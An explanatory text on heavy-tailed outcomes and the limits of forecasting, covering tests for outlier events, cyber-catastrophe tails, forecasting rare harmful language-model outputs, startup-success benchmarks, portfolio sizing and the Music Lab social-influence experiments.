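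In the ten invented sizes from the discussion of short records, the two largest are 480 and 130, and the gap between their logarithms is 1.31. The average for the other nine is 1.26. The ratio is 1.04, and chance alone would produce a larger one 37% of the time. To count as an outlier at the 5% level, the largest case would have to be about 11,000 instead of 480. For the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, the test depends on its sixfold lead over the next largest attack. Chance alone would produce such a lead about 8% of the time, so the attack is not clearly a dragon king.

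The test has several weaknesses. Two dragon kings of similar size leave only a small gap between them, so a test of the top case alone can miss both. Testing several different numbers of top cases solves this but raises the chance of a false alarm. A log-normal or truncated tail in the smaller cases also distorts the comparison. A large gap shows at most that the top case is unusual, so evidence of a second mechanism must come from studying the events themselves.

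Some forecasts depend on there being no such mechanism. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) had only four cyber catastrophes (events with losses of a billion dollars or more) in their insurance claims for 2020–2024. To have enough data to fit a tail, they added over 150 smaller events with at least two victims and assumed that small and large events come from one distribution. Because claims don't record total losses, they ranked events by the number of organisations that filed claims, weighted by year. All four catastrophes ranked in the top ten. A power law was plausible, with events becoming five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size (a κ of about 0.70 to 0.85).

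They extend this tail to an event 100 times the largest of those five years and expect one about every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. An event that size should be 25 to 49 times rarer than the largest observed one. If the largest is a once-in-five-years event, the expected wait is 125 to 245 years, a range that includes their estimate. But the once-in-five-years rate is based on a single event. If that was really a once-in-twenty-years event that happened to fall in the period, the expected wait is four times as long. The number of victims also can't exceed the number of insured organisations.

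### Checking the extension with language models

Storms and blackouts large enough to test these forecasts may take centuries to occur. Researchers can test forecasts about language models much sooner, by fitting a tail to the results from a small set of prompts and then running a set a hundred times larger.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how risky the worst prompt would be once a model had received far more prompts than its developers tested. For each prompt, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a particular harmful output. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they indicate how close each prompt comes to causing a failure.

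"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" converts the probability p that a prompt causes a given output into a score, −ln(−ln p). It assumes that the share of prompts scoring above a given level falls exponentially at high scores, which is the same as assuming a power law for the tail of 1/(−ln p). The conversion removes the ceiling, much as Cirillo and Taleb's does, because p cannot exceed 1 but 1/(−ln p) has no limit. Suppose that the power law's exponent, κ, is 4 and the worst of the tested prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the output. Among a hundred times as many prompts, the worst prompt's −ln p would be smaller by a factor of 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, and its chance of causing the output would be about 1.3%.

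The forecast uses a straight line through the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues compared it with a log-normal for −ln p fitted to all the scores. They wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000 others.

| Result for the worst prompt | Power-law tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
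| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02. The forecasts improved with more data. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts had no larger an average error for 90,000 new prompts than for 10,000, although few separate trials of the larger size fit into 100,000 prompts. The power law's advantage isn't entirely due to its shape, because the log-normal also had to fit the ordinary prompts.

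These tests drew the small and large sets from the same source. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) did the same in a shorter extension, forecasting reliably from 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to the other 70%. That set contains 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so a random split puts versions of nearly every question on both sides, which makes the forecast easier.

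Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models, it underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low even though it extended from 250 prompts to only 2,050.

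The forecast error can be separated into three parts. The first is noise in the few scores that determine the line, which on average makes forecasts slightly too high. The second is curvature. If the tail is heavier than assumed, the forecast is too low. The third arises when the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the small one lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably include none, while ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred. The scores of ordinary prompts may carry no information about the dangerous ones.

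Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model to make its tail easier to extend. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 in one artificial setting and about 60 in another. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that changed the model very little cut it by a factor of about 3. The training requires scores from the larger set, so it works only when someone can already observe the extremes for some groups of prompts and wants forecasts for new groups of the same kind.

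## Naming the winners in advance

A forecaster can use a fitted tail to estimate how many very large outcomes a group will produce, but not which members will produce them. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 45,000 American startups raised more than $100,000 between 2010 and 2018, and that 1.9% of startups at this stage eventually succeed. Success here means a sale or stock-market listing at more than $500 million, or more than $500 million raised from investors. These figures imply about 855 successes. If the companies' fates were independent, the actual number would have a 95% chance of being within 60 of that, but someone who picked one company at random would still be wrong 98% of the time.

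### Signal plus noise

To name winners, a forecaster needs a signal, meaning some fact or score that is known beforehand and tends to be higher for future giants. Let S be the signal and Y the logarithm of the outcome, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simplest model of how they are related is

Y = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) · ε,

where ρ is the correlation between signal and outcome, and ε is noise that follows a bell curve and is independent of the signal. The signal supplies a share ρ² of the variance and the noise supplies the rest. Since Y is a logarithm, the sizes themselves are log-normal.

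The top 1% of outcomes have Y above 2.326. For a candidate whose signal is z standard deviations above average, Y follows a bell curve with average ρz and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), so

P(top 1%, given signal z) = Φ((ρz − 2.326) / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average.

| Signal, in standard deviations above average | Candidates with a signal at least this strong | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
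|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 17% | 38% | 80% |

A correlation of 0.5 between signal and outcome is respectable for a forecast of human affairs, but even a candidate in the top 0.13% on such a signal will probably miss the top 1% of outcomes. To have an even chance, a candidate would need to score 4.65 standard deviations above average on the signal, which about one in 600,000 candidates does. A very accurate signal can also count against a candidate. With ρ = 0.9, someone who scores one standard deviation above average has almost no chance of reaching the top 1%, because the forecaster can tell that they are good but not exceptional.

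Most winners don't stand out beforehand. Among 100,000 candidates, about 135 have a signal of 3 or more. With ρ = 0.5, about 29 of them finish among the 1,000 winners, and the other 971 or so winners have weaker signals. The average winner has a signal of 1.3, which 9% of all candidates reach.

ρ can be low because the signal measures quality poorly or because quality has little influence on the outcome. If quality has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome and the signal has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, then ρ is about 0.5, provided the signal's errors are unrelated to luck. Better data on quality could then raise ρ to at most 0.71.

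### When luck follows a power law

The formula assumes that noise in the logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose instead that size is quality multiplied by luck, and that luck follows a power law with κ = 1.4 and a minimum of 1. Quality is log-normal, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. A candidate of quality q then reaches a size of at least x, where x is larger than q, with probability (q/x)^1.4. The correlation between the logarithms of quality and size is 0.81. The next table compares this case with bell-curve luck at the same correlation.

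| | Bell-curve luck | Power-law luck |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the top 1% for a candidate 3 standard deviations above average in quality | 58% | 25% |
| Chance of the top 0.01% for the same candidate | 1.4% | 0.25% |
| Average quality of the top 1%, in standard deviations | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Average quality of the top 0.01% | 3.2 | 1.4 |

When luck follows a power law, a larger success is evidence of higher quality only up to a certain size, whereas with bell-curve luck this holds at any size. Beyond that size, the chances that two candidates with qualities q₁ and q₂ reach a target x are in the ratio (q₁/q₂)^1.4, whatever x is. The mix of qualities among the winners therefore stays the same as the target rises, and any further difference in size comes from luck.

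Luck dominates even more when it adds to skill instead of multiplying it. When skill follows a bell curve and luck follows a power law, one term makes up nearly all of a very large total (the single big jump principle), and that term is almost always luck. For example, if skill has a standard deviation of 1 and is added to the power-law luck above, a candidate two standard deviations above average in skill is only 3% more likely than an average one to exceed a total of 100.

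Stricter selection can therefore lower the average skill of those selected. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens model performance as skill plus noise and find that this average may rise at first and later fall as selection becomes stricter. In the example above, once the bar is high, raising it further moves the average skill of those who exceed it back towards the average of the whole group. Someone who studies only the most spectacular successes to learn what a future winner looks like may be studying mostly luck.

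### Skill and luck on Twitter

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, made the first careful attempt to measure how much of success anyone could forecast in advance. They write success as s = f(q) + ε, where q is skill in a broad sense that includes quality and appeal, and ε is luck. The share of the variance that remains when skill is known is

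F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R².

Here S is success (above, it was the signal), Q is skill, and R² is the share of the variance in outcomes that a forecast explains. If F is near 0, skill explains almost all of the variation in success, so a perfect measure of skill would give almost perfect forecasts. If F is near 1, even a perfect measure would help very little. In the signal-plus-noise model, R² equals ρ² for forecasts of the logarithm of size.

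They collected 852 million tweets that 51 million users posted in February 2015, each linking to one of 100 popular English-language websites. They counted retweets until the end of March. Fewer than 3% of the tweets spread to ten or more users. The model learned from the first three weeks of tweets and then forecast how many retweets the last week's tweets would get.

| Information given to the model | R² |
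|---|---|
| Website, subject and other facts about the content | close to 0 |
| The same, plus how often earlier tweets of the same link were retweeted | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | almost 0.2 |
| The user's average retweets on earlier tweets as well | 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete data |

The user's past success alone did nearly as well as all the information together. It is useful for forecasting but explains little about why some users succeed, because an average of past retweets combines audience size, talent and the lingering effect of earlier luck.

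Forecasts for groups were much better than forecasts for individual tweets. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study by Eytan Bakshy and others. In that study, average predicted and actual sizes matched almost perfectly (R² of about 0.98), but forecasts for single cascades explained only a third of the variance. The model could predict roughly how far a kind of tweet would spread on average, and most of the remaining variation was among tweets with similar values for the features it used.

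The other half of the variance could come from luck or from missing data. The plateau is only weak evidence for luck, because the missing information could be of a kind that nobody collected. Martin and colleagues therefore simulated a version of Twitter in which they knew everything. It had 7 million users, with follower counts drawn from a power law with κ of about 1.05 (a density exponent of 2.05). Each product's quality was its reproduction number R₀, the average number of further users that each person who shares it infects. They ran 8 billion cascades, including 1,000 for each combination of starting user and quality, so the variation within a combination was due to luck alone.

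With identical products and a realistic R₀ of 0.2 to 0.3, a forecaster with perfect knowledge reached an R² of 0.93, because the starting user accounted for nearly all the differences in outcome. When R₀ averaged 0.2 but varied by 15% between products, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each product's exact quality.

More variation in quality makes success harder to forecast, probably because, according to Martin and colleagues, some products then have a high R₀, and their cascades are both larger and more erratic. A simple branching process, in which each sharer infects a random number of others with average R₀, shows why the products most likely to become giants are also the least predictable. The average cascade size is 1/(1 − R₀) and the variance is R₀/(1 − R₀)³. Raising R₀ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the average cascade 4 times as large and the variance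 256 times as large.

Imperfect knowledge of quality lowers the limit further. With identical products and an R₀ of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the forecaster's estimate of R₀ grew from 20% to 30%.

These limits depend on one model of how things spread, which leaves out much of how people behave. When sizes are heavy-tailed, a few huge cascades can also determine R², because it squares the errors. Still, the simulations show that forecasts can be imperfect even with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions. Simulating each cascade 1,000 times is like rerunning the same market, which Salganik and colleagues did with real listeners.

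### What later work has added

The apparent limit depends heavily on how researchers measure accuracy. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) reused the Twitter data with a single simple model, which forecast the logarithm of cascade size from the user's past success. They varied only how they scored the forecasts and filtered out unpopular tweets. Without either making a mistake, one researcher could measure R² on all the data and conclude that 60% of the variance was unexplained, while another could filter the data, use the AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure) and call the same forecasts "extremely accurate". An R² of 0.4 corresponds to ρ = 0.63, and in the signal-plus-noise model that gives a candidate with a signal of 3 a 29% chance of reaching the top 1%.

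More recent studies of online popularity also find that content alone is a weak signal. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) reports a "content ceiling" for models given only a meme's images and text. Even sophisticated ones reached an average precision of only about 0.13. Average precision measures how close the true successes are to the top of a ranked list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the base rate. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) reports 0.358 on a different set of 118,331 Reddit posts, using a model that also takes in which topics are attracting attention on Wikipedia that day. Adding those trends raised the score by only 0.003. The two scores aren't evidence that forecasting improved between the studies, because a random ranking would score differently on each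 data set.

Researchers also disagree about whether such limits on prediction are permanent. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) uses in-depth interviews to explain why children who look identical in the data have different outcomes. Some differences arise from events after the data end, some from facts that nobody recorded, and some from facts recorded too coarsely. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, reply that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the available information and methods. Nobody can know how much of today's error is true randomness, because that would require first removing every other source of error.

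This is a fair warning against treating an R² of 0.48 as a fixed limit. It applies less to forecasts made in advance, because better records can fill in missing facts and refine coarse ones but can't include events that haven't happened yet. The simulated forecaster had no missing facts and still faced a limit. Yan and Rahal accept that randomness grows with the time to the outcome, so a person's vote in the next election is easier to forecast than their vote three elections later. Startups take about a decade to succeed, so forecasts of their success face this added randomness.

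### Founders

VCBench is a public test of whether a forecaster can pick successful founders from their careers alone. Chen and colleagues assembled 9,000 profiles of mostly American founders, listing their education, jobs and earlier companies, but nothing from after they founded the company in question. Of these founders, 810 succeeded, a base rate of 9%. The researchers set this rate well above the real 1.9% to have enough successes to measure.

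In any test of forecasts on past events, a language model may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. Chen and colleagues removed names, employers and dates from the founders' profiles to make the founders harder to recognise. A model with web access correctly identified 77% of a sample of successful founders before this step and 15% after it. GPT-4o's precision was 46% on profiles that hid little more than the founder's name and 29% on the anonymous ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition caused most of this gap.

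Three measures describe a list of named winners:

- *Precision* is the share of the named candidates who succeed.
- *Recall* is the share of all successes that the list includes.
- *Lift* is precision divided by the base rate, or how many times better the list is than random picks.

GPT-4o, for example, predicted that about 450 founders would succeed, and about 131 of them did. Its precision was therefore 29%, its recall 16% (131 of 810) and its lift 3.2. In the signal-plus-noise model, a signal with ρ of about 0.4 would do equally well.

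The nine language models, all from 2025 or earlier, differed widely in how they traded precision against recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 69% of the successes, but its 13% precision was barely better than random picks. DeepSeek-V3 had 59% precision but identified only 3% of the successes, or about 24 founders. Its precision is uncertain because it ranged from 42% to 83% across parts of the data, and the model picked nobody in one part.

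### What a threefold lift is worth

A threefold lift means that 27 of every 100 named founders succeed at VCBench's base rate of 9%, but fewer than 6 do at the real rate of 1.9%. A forecaster who named 1,000 of the 45,000 startups with a threefold lift would find only 57 of the 855 successes. This is still a valuable skill. Chen and colleagues put the precision of leading venture capital firms at 5.6%, a lift of 2.9, and that of the startup programme Y Combinator at 3.2%, a lift of 1.7.

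Lift does not carry over from one base rate to another, but the rates at which a forecaster names successes and failures might. GPT-4o named 16.2% of the successes and 3.9% of the failures, so the odds of success for a founder it names are 16.2/3.9, or about 4.15, times the base odds. At a base rate of 1.9%, those odds would be 4.15 × 0.019/0.981, or about 0.080, which gives a precision of 7.4% and a lift of 3.9, compared with 3.2 at a base rate of 9%. DeepSeek-V3's lift would rise from 6.6 to about 11.6. Lift cannot exceed about 11 at a base rate of 9%, because precision cannot exceed 100%.

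Chen and colleagues warn that such comparisons may not hold in practice, and there is good reason to expect worse results. They define failures as companies that raised between $100,000 and $4 million and then got no exit or substantial further funding within eight years. A company that sold for $100 million counts as neither a success nor a failure, and such in-between cases are common. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) classes 4.1% of 37,569 mostly AI-related startups as successes, 42.9% as failures and 53.0% as ambiguous. Real investors have to tell future giants from moderately successful companies, which probably resemble them more than the failures do. Investors also compete for deals and see only some of them, so comparing their record with a model's could mislead in either direction.

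Comparing a model's precision with the base rate of a different sample can exaggerate its performance. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) reports a precision of 25.1% on VCBench for an ordinary statistical model, and describes it as roughly 13 times better than the average venture fund. The factor of 13 comes from dividing 25.1% by the real base rate of 1.9%, but the VCBench sample has a base rate of 9%, so the lift (precision divided by base rate) is 2.8. If the model's error rates stayed the same at the real base rate, its precision would be about 6% and its lift 3.2.

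The benchmark's main score has the same weakness. F₀.₅ combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, giving more weight to precision. GPT-4o scored highest of the nine models, at 0.251. Someone who named every founder would score 0.110 on VCBench. The same strategy would score 0.285 on the test pools in *From Ideas to Actions*, because they contain 24.2% successes by design. That is higher than GPT-4o's score on VCBench. The paper rightly cautions that its scores describe those pools and not the wider population.

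An unusually high lift is also a reason to check the inputs. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a lift of 10.3 at a base rate of about 8%, which means a precision of over 80%. Its model first predicts each startup's total funding, with an average error below 4%. It seems very unlikely that anyone could forecast funding so accurately from a founder's background. The inputs probably include information about the outcome, for instance in company descriptions written after the company had grown. Funding also partly defines success in this study, so any such leak would inflate the lift.

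### How much founders' careers reveal

*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) reports more than 120 experiments on VCBench and finds that one rule accounted for most of the model's score. The rule predicts success for every founder who has previously sold a company or taken one public. In the training data, 23% of founders with one earlier exit succeeded, as did 60% of those with two, compared with 8.5% of the rest. The rule alone scored 0.289 on the validation data, and a model with 28 carefully built features scored 0.303. On the 4,500 profiles that the organisers keep private, the full model picked 224 founders, of whom 73 succeeded, a lift of 3.6.

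The rule cannot help with the 84% of successful founders who had no earlier exit. Ihlamur found nothing in their careers that reliably separated them from the failures, and concludes that the data don't contain enough information to score much higher than he did. But he also reports that a language model trained on the task had reached 0.366, the best score on the leaderboard at the time, so the data allow at least a somewhat higher score than his methods reached. His claim that career records omit things that matter, such as the idea, the rest of the team and the timing, is better supported.

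### Product launches

*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) tests a different signal, how users receive a product on the day it launches. It covers 67,292 launches featured on Product Hunt, a website where users vote for new products. The task is to forecast which companies will raise a Series A, usually the first large round of venture funding, within 18 months. Only 528 launches (0.78%) were followed by one. Votes and comments are early signs of popularity, but they come before the funding.

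The researchers compared 144 configurations of standard machine-learning models on validation data that contained 53 successes and combined the best ones. They then scored the combined model on test data with 103 successes.

| Model | Average precision, validation | Average precision, test |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination | 0.126 | 0.037 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Best of three language models | 0.034 | not given |
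| Random ranking | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, did about as well as the best language model. The language model had lower average precision but a slightly higher F₀.₅ (0.129 against 0.127), although the paper says the language models scored lower on both. The most capable of the three language models did not do best. This is a narrow test of language models, since they received eleven rounded numbers and labels per launch, with no product names or descriptions, and the researchers tried only one prompt.

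Ihlamur and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.126 to 0.037 to picking the best of 144 configurations by validation score. Each score is the configuration's real quality plus noise from having only 53 successes, so the highest score probably benefited from luck that does not repeat on new data. Other causes probably contributed, since the researchers had adjusted part of the winning combination to the validation data itself, and the logistic regression, from a family of only 20 configurations, also lost almost half its score.

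The combination's performance on the test data was modest but useful. Of the 50 launches it ranked highest, about 5 led to a Series A. That is a lift of 13, but those 5 are only 5% of the successes. The lift may be slightly overstated, because the researchers counted the founders' followers in 2026, and some of those followers came with the company's later success. The share of launches that lead to funding also varies considerably with the state of the venture market, so a lift measured over several years may not hold in the next one.

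Such forecasts are slow to test because startup success takes up to 7–10 years to appear, as *YC Bench* (2026) notes. The benchmark instead scores forecasts of how startups in a Y Combinator batch stand after three months, judged by public signs of customer interest and web visibility. This gives much faster feedback, but the forecasts help predict eventual success only to the extent that those signs are linked to it. If a signal has a correlation of 0.6 with the three-month score, and that score has a correlation of 0.5 with the final outcome, the signal's correlation with the outcome is 0.3, unless it also carries information about the outcome that the score misses.

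### How many bets to make

An investor who can't name the winners in advance can make more bets. If each bet independently has a probability p = 1.9% of being a winner, forty bets have a 46% chance of including none, and the investor needs 156 for a 95% chance of at least one. With a threefold lift (p = 5.7%), the chance of no winner in forty bets falls to 10%, and 51 bets are enough for a 95% chance of at least one.

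Heavy tails are another reason to spread bets, because winners differ enormously in size. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of their total market value. A random portfolio of 40 of these companies has an 82% chance of including none of the top 0.5%, and without them its companies would be worth, on average, at most about a third as much as the average Y Combinator company. Spreading money over more companies leaves the expected return the same but brings a typical investor's return closer to it. Small portfolios usually fall far short of the expected return.

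Making many bets helps less when their outcomes are correlated. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) models 40 deals whose outcomes are linked through shared industries, regions and types of founder.

| Chance that each deal wins | No winner in 40 deals if independent | No winner in 40 deals if linked |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.5% | 54.6% |
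| 4% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| 8% | 3.7% | 14.0% |
| 16% | 0.1% | 3.1% |

The expected number of winners is the same in both columns, but when deals are linked, winners tend to come together or not at all. In a simplified version where every pair of deals has a correlation of 0.12 and each deal has a 4% chance of being a winner, an investor needs about 185 deals for a 95% chance of at least one winner, compared with 74 if the deals are independent. The size of the effect is uncertain because 0.12 is the average correlation that Sakamoto and colleagues assume, which they took from models of bank loans.

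They also compare ways of choosing the 40 deals. A portfolio restricted to experienced founders in California's AI industry has a 28.6% chance of containing no winner, and one of experienced founders across three industries and two states has a 28.0% chance. A portfolio spread evenly over every group, half of it first-time founders, has a 37.5% chance. Choosing better candidates matters more here than spreading out, though the result depends on the success rates the researchers assigned to each group.

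Adding bets also stops being profitable once the remaining candidates are too weak. Suppose a top-1% outcome returns 100 times the stake and anything else returns nothing, so a random bet breaks even on average. In the signal-plus-noise model with ρ = 0.5, the strongest 27% of candidates are worth backing, since each has more than a 1% chance of a top-1% outcome. With ρ = 0.9, only the strongest 7% are. A better signal therefore justifies fewer bets, and an investor with no signal gains nothing on average from any bet.

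The argument for spreading can reverse when the heavy tail is on the side of losses. Compare taking the whole of one risk with taking an nth share of n independent risks of the same kind. By the single big jump, the chance that the average of the n losses exceeds some very large x is about n times the chance that one loss exceeds nx, or

n · (nx / x_min)^(−κ) = n^(1−κ) · (x / x_min)^(−κ).

If κ is 1.4, an insurer that takes a tenth of each of ten risks, instead of all of one, cuts its chance of a very large loss to 40% of what it was. If κ is 0.8, within the range that Henderson and colleagues found for cyber catastrophes, sharing makes such a loss about 1.6 times as likely, at least until losses come near their ceiling. In that case, the insurer's smaller share of each catastrophe doesn't make up for its greater chance of being exposed to an extreme one.

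## Rerunning the same market

A start-up becomes a giant only once, so we can't tell from its history how often it would have failed if it had launched again under the same conditions. The same is true of books. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter novel before it sold millions of copies, and its sales could be explained by luck or by readers seeing what the publishers had missed. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) explains that rerunning history several times from the day of publication would settle the question. If the book became a hit in only some of the runs, its success was partly chance. Nobody can do this with a real book, but researchers can build a small market and run several copies of it side by side.

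### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Its 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. A radio DJ and a music editor looked through the list beforehand and recognised none of the bands.

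The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an "independent" world, which gave no information about other people's choices. It randomly divided the rest among eight "influence" worlds, each of which showed how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the eight influence worlds, with about 700 people each, were eight runs of the same market from the same starting conditions.

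Each of the two experiments had about 7,000 participants. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and participants in the influence worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the current most popular song, compared with 7% for an average song. The second strengthened the influence by listing the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The chance of listening to the most popular song rose to almost 50%, and the chance for a middling song was about 5%.

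A song's success is its market share, m, the fraction of all downloads in its world. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality between songs by the Gini coefficient,

G = Σ_i Σ_j |m_i − m_j| / 2S,

where S is the number of songs. G is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song takes everything. For unpredictability, they took each pair of worlds j and k and calculated how much a song's share differed between them:

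u_i = average of |m_(i,j) − m_(i,k)| over all 28 pairs of worlds.

The unpredictability of the market, U, is the average of u_i over the songs. With 48 songs, 24 × U is the fraction of downloads that would have to move to other songs to make two typical worlds identical. Worlds would differ somewhat even if nobody influenced anyone, because 700 people are a small sample. To measure this difference, the researchers made the independent world twice as large as the others, split it at random into halves 1,000 times, and calculated U between the halves.

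Influence increased both inequality (G) and unpredictability (U). In the first experiment, G was 0.24 in the independent world and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the influence worlds. In the second, it was 0.19 in the independent world and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the influence worlds, so every influence world in the second experiment was more unequal than any world in the first. U was higher with influence in both experiments. It was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p of about 0.06).

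A song's share in the independent world measures its appeal to these listeners when nobody influences them. Salganik and colleagues report, without counts, that the best songs rarely did poorly, the worst rarely did well, and any other result was possible. According to van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a single song was the most popular in seven of the eight influence worlds of the second experiment. In the eighth, it lost to a song that did not do especially well anywhere else. The winner was thus fairly predictable in this small market, but the size of its win was not. The most appealing songs had the least predictable market shares.

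### What perfect market research would be worth

Salganik and Watts estimated how well an executive could forecast the market shares in an influence world. They added up the absolute errors over all 48 songs, which gives a total between 0 and 2. In the second experiment, an executive who knew nothing and gave every song an equal share would have an error of 0.77. One who knew every song's appeal would have an error of 0.65, only 16% lower.

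Success in a different market was an even weaker predictor. A third experiment had two influence worlds and 2,930 participants, who were older and more international. Compared with a guess of equal shares, using the outcome of one of these worlds to forecast the second experiment reduced the error by just 2%, and forecasting in the other direction increased it by 3%. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half of six of the eight worlds in the second experiment but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third.

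The 16% figure probably understates how well market research can forecast, because the executive in this exercise uses appeal itself as the forecast. Influence exaggerates the differences between songs, and an executive who knew that could stretch the forecast shares to match. Correlations allow for some of this stretching. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) recalculated the correlation between appeal and market share from the original data and found 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.56 in the second. A straight line fitted to appeal would therefore explain about 55% and 31% of the variance. Martin and colleagues' model of Twitter explained 48%, although it used users' past success rather than a direct measure of appeal.

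Participants in the third experiment also listened to about twice as many songs, and their two worlds seemed to differ less. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. If so, markets where people sample widely are easier to forecast.

### Whether popularity drifts back to appeal

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real. They let downloads build up in two worlds and then inverted the chart, swapping the positions and displayed download counts of the first and last songs, the second and 47th, and so on. Less appealing songs at first got more downloads than they would have without the inversion. The correlation between appeal and popularity fell, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

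Van de Rijt found that the swap had favoured the less appealing song in 20 of the 24 pairs, and that the better song then gained ground in all 20. He also compared downloads of the original top and bottom songs among the later half of participants. The former leader was ahead by 99 to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other. He describes both as a recovery, but 75 to 74 is effectively a tie. Still, the former leader had started at the bottom of a list that people had to scroll through.

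He then reanalysed the 2006 experiments, which had no inversion. He split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely each half's ranking of the songs matched their ranking by appeal. The later half matched more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. The table averages his figures over the eight worlds of each experiment. The last column gives the correlation that an equally small sample of independent choices would reach.

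| | Earlier half | Later half | Independent choices, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (random order) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2 (sorted by downloads) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete. This is right for the first experiment, but in the second, about a third of the original gap remained. The second experiment's stronger influence also seems closer to that of a real chart.

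He explains this with two competing options, where the worse one, A, has an early lead. The lead can last only if the next person's probability of choosing A is at least A's share of the choices so far. If people weigh what is popular against what they like, the probability is lower, and the share falls. For example, suppose that 15% of people would choose A if left alone and that A has 95% of the early choices. Someone who gives popularity and their own taste equal weight picks A 55% of the time, which lowers the share that later people see.

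The speed of the correction matters as much as its direction. Let a be the share of people who would choose A unaided, s its share of the n choices so far, and w the weight that people give to popularity. The next person chooses A with probability ws + (1 − w)a, and the gap s − a then shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1−w)).

With w = 0.5, as in the example, halving the gap takes four times as many choices. If the 95% came from the first hundred people, A would lose its majority after about 520 choices but would need about 25,600 to come within five percentage points of its natural share. With w = 0.9, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many choices, so in practice the market hardly corrects itself. The slow pace also reconciles van de Rijt's finding with the view of Salganik and colleagues, who saw U level off and did not expect more participants to change it much. With w = 0.7,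 doubling the number of participants would cut an early lead by only 19%, which is easy to miss on a graph.

The real weight may be smaller than that. Van de Rijt ran a new experiment with 5,068 people, who chose between two pictures, texts or pieces of music in seven separate questions. Most of them saw counts that he had rigged at the start to give the less popular option about 93% of the choices. The first hundred people chose that option about half the time, which implies a w of roughly 0.3. By the end, the better option had won a majority in all seven questions. Over the whole run, people who saw the rigged counts chose the worse option 39% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people who saw no counts.

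Lock-in can still happen under other conditions. People may react to which option is ahead, however slim its lead. If 40% would choose A unaided and a lead adds 15 points, 55% choose A and it stays ahead. Popular options may also crowd out the rest. In another version of his experiment, van de Rijt linked each person to two earlier participants and offered only the options those two had chosen. If both had picked the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. A's share then grows whenever more than half of the people who get a real choice pick A. In two of the seven questions, more than half of them picked the worse option, and it locked in.

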